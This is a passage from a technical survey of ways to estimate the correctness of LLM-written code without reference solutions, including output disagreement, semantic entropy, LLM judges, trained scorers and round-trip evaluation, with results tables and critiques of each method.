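The averages also hide large differences between models. An extended version of the paper, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, gives results for each one. These are some of the HumanEval figures:

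| Model | Error | Faulty tasks detected | Error on tasks with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |

The two most accurate models have the lowest detection rates. Claude 4 Opus had almost the same error on tasks where its programs never disagreed as on all tasks, so agreement among its programs was very weak evidence that they were correct. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the low detection rates, because DeepSeek-Coder R1 is nearly as accurate and has a much higher one. The Claude models' incoherence was below 1%, so they probably wrote ten very similar programs for most tasks.

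Sampling more programs helps, at a price. Valentin and colleagues varied the number with GPT-4o:

| Programs per task | Cost for all of MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | $22.03 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% | 82% |

Ten programs cost about two cents per MBPP task, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of programs. Detection rises much more slowly after the first ten. Generating 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000 raised detection by only about three points on MBPP and not at all on HumanEval.

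Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which exposes mistakes but may also cause some. A developer could also get a low incoherence score by lowering the temperature, without improving the model. At a temperature of 0, a model writes nearly the same program every time, so its incoherence is close to zero however bad the program is.

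### Right programs that disagree

Valentin and colleagues write that their method "never produces false positives". A false positive here is a warning about a task that the model always gets right, not a wrong program that passes the tests. The claim follows from the inequality, because a model with zero error must have zero incoherence, but the proof assumes that every input has exactly one correct output.

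Many tasks don't meet this condition because they allow more than one correct output. If the task is to return any divisor of a number, as long as the divisor is greater than 1, then 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 are all correct for 12. A program that returns the smallest of these disagrees with one that returns the largest, although both are right. If a task has ten valid answers and a model is equally likely to give any of them, two of its programs disagree 90% of the time, even though its error is zero.

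Even well-specified contest problems sometimes have several valid answers. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues dropped six of 230 otherwise suitable problems for this reason in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). The share is probably much higher for everyday tasks such as drawing charts or laying out tables.

Vague descriptions cause false alarms too. Two programs for MBPP's square-counting task can give different outputs and both fit its description. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) rewrites clear tasks, including HumanEval's, so that each has at least two plausible readings that lead to different programs. For example, a request to multiply a number's odd digits could mean the digits that are odd or the digits in odd positions. For 234, the first reading gives 3 and the second gives 8.

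*ClarifyGPT* (2023) also samples several programs and compares their outputs, but it treats a disagreement as a sign of an unclear request rather than an incorrect program. Someone has to read the specification to find out which it is. Comparing outputs could still be an easy way for benchmark makers to find tasks that need rewriting.

Invalid inputs are another likely source of false alarms. Liu and colleagues used hand-written conditions to keep such inputs out of HumanEval+. Valentin and colleagues sometimes alter an input by adding or subtracting 10, which can turn 5 into −5. If the task is to compute a factorial, one correct program may return 1 for −5 and another may crash.

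GPT-4o's results suggest that some of the counted faults are harmless. Its HumanEval detection rate of 70.42% matches 50 out of 71 tasks, so about 43% of the benchmark's tasks counted as faulty, although GPT-4o solves about 90% of HumanEval in OpenAI's table. Part of the gap arises because a task counts as faulty if any of the ten programs has an error, but invalid inputs may explain some of the rest.

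### Good rankings and unreliable verdicts

Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models twice, by the share of tasks on which they saw errors and by the share on which they saw disagreements between a model's programs. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace evaluation with reference solutions.

This is good evidence for ranking models, though less precise than it looks. With 16 models, the 95% intervals are about 0.77 to 0.97 on MBPP and about 0.83 to 0.98 on HumanEval. The models also differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank, and both rankings come from the same sampled programs.

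The method can rank models correctly even though it misses a third of the faulty tasks. If one model has faults on 40% of tasks and another on 20%, and the method catches two-thirds of them for both, it flags 27% and 13% of tasks, which is the correct order. The order can reverse if detection rates differ. A model with faults on 30% of tasks and a detection rate of 28% has about 8% of its tasks flagged, so it looks better than a model with faults on 20% and a detection rate of 75%, which has 15% flagged. The detection rates for Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Coder R1 differ by this much on HumanEval, but the ranking was still correct because the Claude models also made the fewest errors.

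Incoherence is less reliable for judging a single task, because errors can't average out as they do over many tasks. If GPT-4o had faults on 71 HumanEval tasks and the method caught 50, then 21 of the remaining 114 tasks, or 18%, were faulty even though no programs disagreed. Someone who accepted programs because they agreed with one another would regularly accept wrong ones. Within a model, the correlation between a task's incoherence and its error averaged only 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval.

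Incoherence is also a poor measure of how high a model's error is. The average incoherence of 12% on MBPP proves that the error is at least 6%, but the measured error was 30%. Some of that 30% may come from faults in MBPP, since every model in the study had an error of at least 23% on it, including models that did very well on HumanEval. If a model consistently interprets a vague description differently from the person who wrote the reference solution, its programs agree with one another but still count as wrong.

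### CodeT's agreement between programs and tests

Agreement can also help choose one program out of many. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has a model write 100 programs for each HumanEval task, then write tests with inputs and expected outputs from the same description. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It then submits a program from the group with the highest score.

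In the paper's example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program behaves like it, so it scores 4. CodeT therefore chooses one of the two that agree.

With the Codex model code-davinci-002, CodeT raised pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. Choosing from the largest group of programs with the same behaviour, without using the expected outputs, reached 55.1% on HumanEval, so the expected outputs in the generated tests added 10.7 points. On the much harder CodeContests, CodeT raised the score only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

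CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely behave alike and that the programs and tests are independent samples, although the same model writes both and may make the same mistake in each. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment by Sun and colleagues, CodeT chose a correct program for 78.1% of HumanEval problems, compared with 68.4% for a random choice, but choosing the program that passed the most tests did slightly better. On MBPP, CodeT did better than this simpler method, at 71.9% compared with 68.6%. On the 14 MBPP tasks with the least useful generated tests, none of the execution-based methods solved more than one.

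### Semantic entropy for code

Several research groups measure disagreement by sorting programs into groups that behave the same way and computing the *semantic entropy* of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where p_i is the share of programs in group i. If all ten programs behave alike, the entropy is 0. If seven behave one way and three another, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Like incoherence, it is zero when every program makes the same mistake.

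Researchers first applied semantic entropy to ordinary text, using a language model to decide which answers mean the same thing. This method works badly for code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that a text-based model put most programs for a task into a single group. The entropy was therefore zero for both right and wrong programs, and it predicted correctness little better than chance. Grouping programs by what they do produced more varied groups and better predictions.

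Deciding whether two programs always behave the same is impossible in general, so each method approximates the answer. Sharma and David (*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, 2025) use symbolic execution, which runs programs on symbols instead of particular values, to look for an input on which two programs differ. This can find a rare difference that random inputs would miss, such as one that appears only when n is exactly 1,000,003, but it becomes slow for programs with many branches. Their system returns no answer when the entropy is above a threshold chosen from the data.

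*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) takes the simpler approach of running all the programs on the same inputs and grouping programs with identical outputs. It draws the programs from several models instead of one.

Entropy does not depend on how much the groups differ. Suppose five programs behave one way and five another. The entropy is 0.69 whether the two groups give different outputs on one input in a thousand or on all of them. Incoherence would be 0.0005 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) addresses this by adding a measure of the distance between groups.

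### Judging one program against its specification

A method that compares many programs needs a lot of computation when each program is long. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) introduces TRAILS, which tries to judge a single program instead. A language model lists situations that the specification covers and writes inputs for them. After the harness runs the program on these inputs, the model receives the specification, one input and the program's output, and judges whether that output is right. TRAILS accepts the program if the model approves a large enough share of the outputs. A threshold of 80% worked best overall.

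The model does not see the code at this last step, because a model that reads faulty code tends to follow its logic. In one example, a program that has to name the winner of a coin game prints "Bob", although Alice moves first and should win. The model accepted this answer when it read the code, but noticed the mistake when it saw only the specification, the input and the output.

Tambon and Papadakis tested three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. On programs for LiveCodeBench problems, TRAILS scored 0.51 to 0.66, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for asking the same models directly whether the code was right. On a harder set of Codeforces problems, TRAILS scored 0.25 to 0.43 and asking directly scored 0.19 to 0.33. TRAILS used 12 to 22 times as many tokens. They also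 chose the 80% threshold using the same problems on which they report results, which probably raises the scores a little.

Unlike incoherence, TRAILS can catch a mistake that a model makes every time, because it checks outputs against the specification. But when an input crashes the program, TRAILS can't determine whether the input or the program is at fault, so it tries to repair the input and discards it if that fails. One faulty program worked when x was no greater than y and recursed endlessly otherwise. TRAILS accepted this program because it judged only the inputs that the program could handle. TRAILS can also accept a wrong output if the judging model misreads the specification in the same way as the model that wrote the program.

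### How often programs share a mistake

All the methods that compare programs depend on wrong programs behaving differently from one another, and sometimes they don't. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a task with an ambiguous description and a worked example that shows the right reading. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs for it. All 20 followed the wrong reading and behaved the same way, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the mistake. Running the worked example would have caught it.

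Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs fail the same tests. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and compared pairs of the remaining faulty programs. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they would share about two failures by chance. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and this rose to 71.8% on tests of extreme cases such as the largest allowed input. Two programs from the same model had more similar failures than two from different models.

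These percentages overstate the problem for incoherence for two reasons. Some tests are harder, so programs with unrelated faults may fail them together. Two programs can also fail the same test with different outputs, which incoherence would detect. But the researchers read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems and found that many failures had a common cause. In one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs because they counted step by step instead of using a formula, and 209 of them came from just four models.

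They also measured how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of having programs vote on each output. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, and groups of five were correct 91% of the time. Groups that mixed programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups from a single model achieved 24%. Incoherence always compares programs from a single model, the case where shared mistakes reduced the benefit more.

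Larger programs show the same pattern. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tested 48 programs, written in three languages by agents from five systems, that had passed 200 acceptance tests. They ran each program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

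Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

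Faults like these are also rare enough for a short test to miss. Even the worst group of three programs, voting together, failed on only 419 of the million inputs. A set of 1,000 random inputs, the number that Valentin and colleagues use, has about a one-in-three chance of including any of those 419. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

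It isn't clear whether stronger models share more mistakes or fewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, but it mostly tested general benchmark questions, not code. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but their study left out the largest models available. Different models often converge on the same wrong program, a problem that *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) calls the "popularity trap".

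Using several models reduces shared mistakes but doesn't help to score one model, since a disagreement between two models doesn't show which is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) suggests changing the task. The model solves both the original problem and a transformed version of it, and the two solutions are checked for consistency. A mistake in one is less likely to reappear in a matching form in the other. The paper proves that such agreement is stronger evidence than a plain majority, but the proof assumes that models don't carry their errors through the transformation. A model that misunderstands the description could well misunderstand both versions in the same way.

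## Scoring code with a model as the judge

Measuring incoherence requires running the programs. A language model can instead read a program and its specification and rate whether the program is correct. This requires a written specification but no tests, reference solution or working software environment, so it could be used in domains such as instrument control, where running code is slow or risky. The judge can be a general model that follows written instructions or a smaller model trained to produce a score.

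### A prompted judge: ICE-Score

Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, had GPT-3.5 grade programs as follows:

1. A prompt tells the model to rate one quality of a program, such as functional correctness.
2. The prompt defines the scale. A program that fails every possible test scores 0, and one that passes them all scores 4.
3. The prompt lists the steps: read the problem, check whether the program does everything the problem requires, and assign a score.
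4. The problem and the program follow, with a reference solution if there is one.
5. The model answers at temperature 0, and a script extracts the number.

Zhuo used GPT-3.5 as the judge without further training, so the judge learned nothing from test labels. It relies on what GPT-3.5 learned from its general training data. Zhuo marks HumanEval's Python problems as likely to be in that data, so the judge may have memorized some solutions.

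Zhuo checked the judge's scores against test results for up to 20 Codex programs per HumanEval problem, in four languages. Among programs for the same problem, the two agreed with an average Kendall's tau of 0.34, where 0 means no agreement and 1 a perfect match. The best method that compares text with a reference solution reached 0.25. But when Zhuo pooled the programs from all problems, the judge's tau was 0.31, the same as that of METEOR, a text-overlap measure. Apparently, a score of 3 didn't mean the same thing on every problem. Giving the judge the reference solution raised the pooled figure to 0.41. In *CodeJudge*, Tong and Zhang (2024) also found that, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, all three prompting methods they compared did worse without a reference.

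### A trained scorer: MATCH

Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, trained a small scorer instead. One encoder, a network that converts text into a list of numbers (a vector), processes the task description t, and another processes the program c. A further layer maps both vectors into a shared space, and the score f(t, c) is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce this loss:

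$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} 1 - f(t,c) & \text{if the program is right} \\ \max(0,\, f(t,c) - m) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The first line pulls the vectors of a task and a correct program together. The second pushes the vector of an incorrect program away from the task's vector until their similarity falls below a margin m. For graded labels, the loss is the squared difference between (1 + f)/2 and the label divided by its maximum, so a program that passes half its tests has a target cosine of 0.

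Ghoummaid and colleagues trained separate versions on three sets of labels:

| Data | Label on each program | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval in four languages | pass or fail | the benchmark's tests |
| MBPP-Eval | share of tests passed | about 100 generated tests per task |
| CoNaLa, short Python requests from StackOverflow | usefulness from 0 to 4 | experienced developers |

MATCH therefore needs no tests to score a program, but it does need labelled programs for training. Two of its three versions learned from test results, and the third learned from about 12,900 human ratings. Even the variants with frozen encoders train their last layer on such labels. Ghoummaid and colleagues mention Verilog, a hardware language, and COBOL as languages where tests are hard to write, but training a version for either would first require labelled programs.

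On HumanEval, MATCH's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 to 0.70 with the test results, depending on the language, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for ICE-Score with GPT-4o. The comparison favours MATCH because it had trained on other programs from the same benchmark. The training and test data were split randomly, so MATCH had also seen some of the test tasks if programs for the same task landed in both sets. Ghoummaid and colleagues acknowledge that its performance on entirely new tasks is uncertain. They also designed it to give high scores to code with small typos, because a developer can easily fix those, so a high score doesn't mean that the program runs.

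### How well judges tell right from wrong

Plain accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a model judges code. For CodeJudge-Eval, an early test, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) collected 1,860 programs that 16 models had written for APPS problems, and 12 models had to classify each as correct, unable to compile or otherwise faulty. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time, but always answering "otherwise faulty" would have scored 81.2%. By macro F1, which weights the three classes equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 51 out of 100, while random guessing scored 26. Models also misjudged programs for problems that they could solve themselves.

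*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXIOMBENCH, which was built to have a more even mix of good and bad code. Its 1,962 programs in Python, Java and C++ are scored from 0 to 5 according to the work needed to make them ready for use. Four language models damaged working solutions by following written rules, such as one to introduce an off-by-one error. Tests then checked whether each program still worked. The zero-point items pair a program with an unrelated task.

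An expert with 14 years of programming experience then reviewed every score and left 73% unchanged. The review took 14 hours, about 25 seconds per program. This was feasible only because the tests had already shown whether each program worked, so the expert looked at the changes from the original and judged code quality and the size of the repair. Two other experts scored a sample of 196 programs, with almost perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97). Their agreement supports the finer grades, but the tests still determine which programs are correct.

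With zero-point items excluded, ICE-Score's ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.40 with the true scores, whether the judge was DeepSeek-V3.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Methods that compare text with a reference reached only 0.11 to 0.15. However, the judges' scores were much too low, averaging 1.4 to 2.4 against a true average of 2.9. On whether a program works, ICE-Score's Matthews correlation was 0.35 to 0.40, well short of reliable.

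Newer models do much better, at least on short programs. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 pairs of Verilog modules, one right and one wrong. The judge saw the specification and one module at a time and couldn't simulate anything. These are five of the results:

| Judge | Wrong modules accepted | Right modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
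| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Across 12 models, judges rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted incorrect ones 59 times. Mahmud traced many of the rejections to misapplied Verilog rules and to requirements that aren't in the specification, such as a particular reset style.

Some apparent mistakes by judges are mistakes in the labels. In November 2026, Farrag had six current models judge 1,036 Python and Java programs, mostly from HumanEval and MBPP (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 2026). Asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the programs labeled wrong and rejected 10.6% of those labeled right. Farrag then examined the rejected programs and found that many were faulty, often on inputs the tests had missed. With corrected labels, the judges rejected only 3.7% of the right programs. That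 figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs a judge had rejected. The models had probably also seen many of these problems in training, and judging is easier for a model that has memorized the reference solution than for one working in a new domain.

A judge with a low error rate can still wrongly reject many programs when most of the code is correct. If 10 of 100 programs are wrong, Farrag's corrected rates imply that a judge would reject 9.9 of the wrong ones and 3.3 of the 90 correct ones, so a quarter of its rejections would be mistaken.

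### Leniency, family preference and surface cues

Judges can also be too lenient. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested models from 2024 on human solutions to beginner contest problems, and GPT-4o accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs. Newer models still miss mistakes in plausible-looking code. On 42 designs where Mahmud had both a real mistake by a code-writing model and a deliberately inserted one, the 12 judges missed the real mistake in 28 of 504 judgments and the inserted one in only 9 of 504. A model's own mistake is harder to spot than a changed operator because it sits in code written to look right. AXIOMBENCH also uses inserted faults, so it may overstate how well judges find mistakes in practice.

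Moon and colleagues then changed the appearance of programs without changing what they do. When they added a comment reading "correct code" to wrong Python programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 65.3% of them, down from 80.7%. A comment that described the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Replacing variable names with random letters made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more wrong programs. Stripping out comments before judging would remove four of the six cues that Moon and colleagues tested, but not variable names. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports similar swings when small models choose between two programs. Hints in the prompt about authority, or the order of the two programs, raised accuracy when they favored the right answer and sharply lowered it when they didn't.

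The evidence that judges prefer code from their own model family is thinner. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured text that resembled their own. AXIOMBENCH can't show whether this holds for code, because both judging models also helped to damage its programs. Mahmud's design mostly avoids this problem, because Qwen models wrote most of the faulty modules and no Qwen model judged them. The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different developer, though this doesn't remove mistakes that models from different developers share.

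### Repairs and what they gained

The simplest fix that worked was to ask for the reason before the verdict. Mahmud's default format asked for the verdict first, and in 15 cases a model gave a verdict and then a reason that supported the opposite one. Putting the reason first and telling the model to trace the logic raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. In a separate comparison on three weaker models, putting the reason first without the tracing instruction raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while asking for tracing after the verdict did not improve it. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

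Other repairs did less:

- **Voting.** Mahmud took the majority of five answers from the same model, and accuracy changed by between −1.3 and 0 points. All five answers agreed on more than 90% of the modules, so the errors weren't random.
- **Asking for an explanation and a fix.** In Farrag's study this raised the share of right programs rejected from 3.7% to 5.9% on the corrected labels. In return, 93% of the fixes to wrong programs passed the tests.
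- **Showing example results.** Farrag ran the specification's own examples and gave the judge the outcomes. This lowered wrongful rejections by 1.5 points on the original labels and by a negligible 0.4 on the corrected ones.
- **Writing tests first.** Moon and colleagues had judges write test cases before scoring, and the surface cues still swayed them.
- **Letting the judge use tools.** On AXIOMBENCH, an agent that could run code raised DeepSeek-V3.1's ranking correlation from 0.40 to 0.49. Its scores became even harsher, and in repeated runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash they varied much more than ICE-Score's. This repair is also unavailable where code can't run.

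Choosing a stronger judge may help more than any of these. With the explain-and-fix prompt and the uncorrected labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. But size and price alone are poor guides, since Haiku beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verilog.

### Reading correctness from a model's activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a program, may carry information about correctness that its answers don't show. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, recorded these activations for pairs of right and wrong programs and found the direction along which the two differed most. A new program's score is its position along this direction. On BigCodeBench tasks, this score picked the right program out of four 50% to 56% of the time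 for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while choosing by the models' stated confidence was right at most 41% of the time. The method needs only a few dozen labelled pairs, but those labels came from tests. When they found the direction on MBPP+ and applied it to BigCodeBench, accuracy fell to between 26% and 48%. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

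### Using a judge where code cannot run

If nobody can run the code, a judge is most useful for deciding what an expert should read first. The defects it reports are often specific enough to check. In 29 of 39 cases where Farrag newly confirmed that a supposedly correct program was faulty, a judge had already identified the defect. The AXIOMBENCH correlations suggest that a judge can also help rank several attempts at the same task.

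The share of programs that a judge accepts is much less useful as a score. Suppose a model writes 70% of its Verilog modules correctly. At the error rates in the table above, Claude Haiku 5.5 would accept about 70% of its modules, Gemini 3.8 Flash 61% and GPT-4.1 only 29%. Someone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. If the judge accepts a share s of all programs, wrongly accepts a share α of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects a share β of the right ones, the true share of right programs is

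$$p = \frac{s - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

The judge's two error rates have to be measured on programs whose correctness is already known, so in a new domain experts must check a sample. They might run a few programs on the real equipment under supervision or work out from the specification what each program should do. Rates from another domain are a poor substitute. In Farrag's study, before the labels were corrected, the same judges rejected 5.5% of the correct programs in the Python version of HumanEval and 14.5% in its Java translation.

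The sample also has to include accepted programs, because α can't be estimated from rejected ones alone. It should cover every model in the comparison, because a judge may be harsher on one model's style than on another's. Even if the judge checks 100 correct programs and rejects 10, the 95% margin on β is about six points either way, so small differences between models would remain uncertain.

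## Whether evaluation without references cuts labour and contamination

Researchers hope that evaluation without references will reduce both contamination and the labour of testing models in new domains. Allamanis and colleagues emphasise the labour savings, while Valentin and colleagues hope for both benefits, with models scored on a continuous stream of new tasks. These benefits need separate checks, because a method can save a lot of labour and still test a model on code it has memorised.

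### What each method still needs

| Method | Specification | Existing code | What decides whether a program is right | Software to run | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written benchmark | people write it | people write a reference solution | tests | yes | everything |
| RTC | the model writes it | yes | the project's own tests | yes | get the project running, read some descriptions |
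| Round trip with an equivalence checker | the model writes it | yes | a proof that old and new code behave alike | a checker for that language | set up the checker, review the cases |
| Incoherence | people write it | no | other programs from the same model | yes, plus an input generator | write specifications, define valid inputs |
| TRAILS | people write it | no | a model that judges outputs | yes | write specifications, choose a threshold |
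| Prompted judge | people write it | no | a model that reads the program | no | write specifications, measure the judge's error rates |
| Trained scorer such as MATCH | people write it | no | a model trained on labelled programs | no | write specifications, label programs |

Writing 150 tasks by hand was estimated earlier to take 665 hours. Measuring incoherence instead removes the 300 hours spent on reference solutions and tests. Choosing tasks, writing specifications and setting up the software still take 215 hours, and reviewing and repairing the specifications takes some part of the remaining 150 hours. The total is between 215 and 365 hours, which saves roughly half the work or somewhat more.

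RTC saves much more labour if a project already has working tests. Nobody has to write tasks, which leaves perhaps 40 hours of software set-up and 10 hours of reading a sample of the model's descriptions.

### An in-house library with tests and without

Suppose a company wants to know which model works best on its own Python invoicing library. If the library has a good test suite, RTC is the obvious choice. If 40% of the sampled regions are unusable, as in the study by Allamanis and colleagues, the company needs to sample about 170 regions to get 100 usable ones.

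Most company code doesn't come with a test suite. Savenkov catalogued 4,225 private repositories and found no automated tests in 73.7% of them, basic tests in 16.3% and comprehensive tests in 10.0%. These figures are based on test files, so they don't show whether the tests still run. Many of the contributors build web and mobile software, so companies in other industries may test more.

Without tests, the choice of method depends on what the code does. A function that adds tax to a price takes numbers and returns a number, so the company can run the original and the rebuilt version on the same large set of inputs and compare their outputs. Somebody still has to define the valid inputs, as Liu and colleagues did by hand for half of HumanEval.

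A function that calls outside services is harder to test. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from private company code. One of its tasks is to repair the tax on invoices, in an environment that includes stand-ins for a tax provider's test and production servers and a ledger database. RTC and incoherence both need stand-ins like these, which take the same kind of labour to build as a beamline simulator.

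Incoherence doesn't need tests but does need a specification for every task, and existing documents rarely provide one. Savenkov found a README file in 50.8% of repositories, and a detailed or comprehensive one in only 15.3%. Even a good README describes the project rather than each function, so the company's programmers would have to write the tasks. A judge needs the same specifications, but it can work even if nobody can get the library to run.

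### Hardware designs

The largest use of round trips in a specialised domain is in hardware design, where engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog. A formal checker can often prove that two descriptions behave alike for every input, which makes tests unnecessary.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 9,696 round-trip tasks for *RTL-BenchLS*, in which a model describes a circuit module and then rebuilds it from the description alone. They had only 705 modules with specifications good enough for an ordinary benchmark. The round-trip tasks saved them from writing thousands of specifications and tests, but they report checking every case manually.

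They also ran eight models both ways on the same modules, which shows whether the cheaper score agrees with the ordinary one:

| Model | Correct from a written specification | Correct after a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.4% | 33.6% |
| CodeV-R1, trained for Verilog | 45.4% | 1.6% |
| QiMeng-SALV, trained for Verilog | 42.0% | 1.3% |
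| Qwen3.5 | 39.1% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.7% | 12.5% |

Both measures rank the six general models in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. The two Verilog specialists rank last by round-trip score, although they write Verilog from a specification better than three of the general models. They are apparently very poor at describing circuits. A specialist that answers every prompt with Verilog would also score zero for breaking the benchmark's rule against hardware code in descriptions. A company that chose a Verilog model by its round-trip score would reject both specialists for a weakness that may not matter to it.

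Omitting a small detail from a description can make the rebuilt circuit wrong. One 49-line module computes a checksum by combining bits at positions 0, 5 and 12. GPT-4o wrote only that "certain bits" were combined, so the rebuilt circuit was wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 named all three positions and rebuilt the module correctly.

### Formal statements

Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, need each theorem stated in a formal language. In *ITPEval*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) tested round trips in four of these languages. Five models formalised 100 English theorem statements, described the results in English and then formalised those descriptions. The proof assistant Rocq accepted 32.7% of the first formal versions and 31.7% of the second. For Lean, another proof assistant, the rates were 10.8% and 11.4%.

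These rates are weak evidence that the meaning survived, because a proof assistant accepts any well-formed statement, even one with a different meaning. In a separate experiment, the models translated theorems from other proof assistants into Lean. An automatic check could prove only 54.0% of the 322 accepted translations equivalent to the reference. The share ranged from 34.5% for GPT-5.5 to 83.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so counting accepted statements would favour some models over others. The check misses some equivalent statements, so the true shares are probably higher. A round trip therefore needs an oracle for meaning as well as for grammar, and in most specialised languages somebody has to build one. *DSL-Bench* (2026) makes the same point about languages for hardware, infrastructure and smart contracts, each of which needs its own validator.

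A solver can supply this oracle for some kinds of logic. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. As measured by a separate language model, the meaning of the English text changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much for rules that failed this check as for rules that passed. But the two versions can agree and both misstate the rule, so Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement necessary but not sufficient. They also had to draft and correct the vocabulary of legal concepts for each domain partly by hand.

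Round trips can also help people check specifications. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formal specification for sorting that requires only an output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In their tool, one model describes the formal specification without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the description with the request. Averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, the tool judged 87.9% to 93.1% correctly, depending on the language, compared with 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model that saw both texts. The team needed 3,234 labelled examples to measure this, so although the method runs without references, validating it still required many of them.

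### Rare programming languages

Scores that depend entirely on a model's own output are uninformative if the model can't write the language at all. FORM is a language for manipulating very long formulas, mostly in particle physics. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model produced a valid FORM program for any of 100 tasks without documentation in the prompt. RTC would give all of these models zero. Incoherence could be more misleading, because a harness that treats identical crashes as identical outputs would record perfect agreement.

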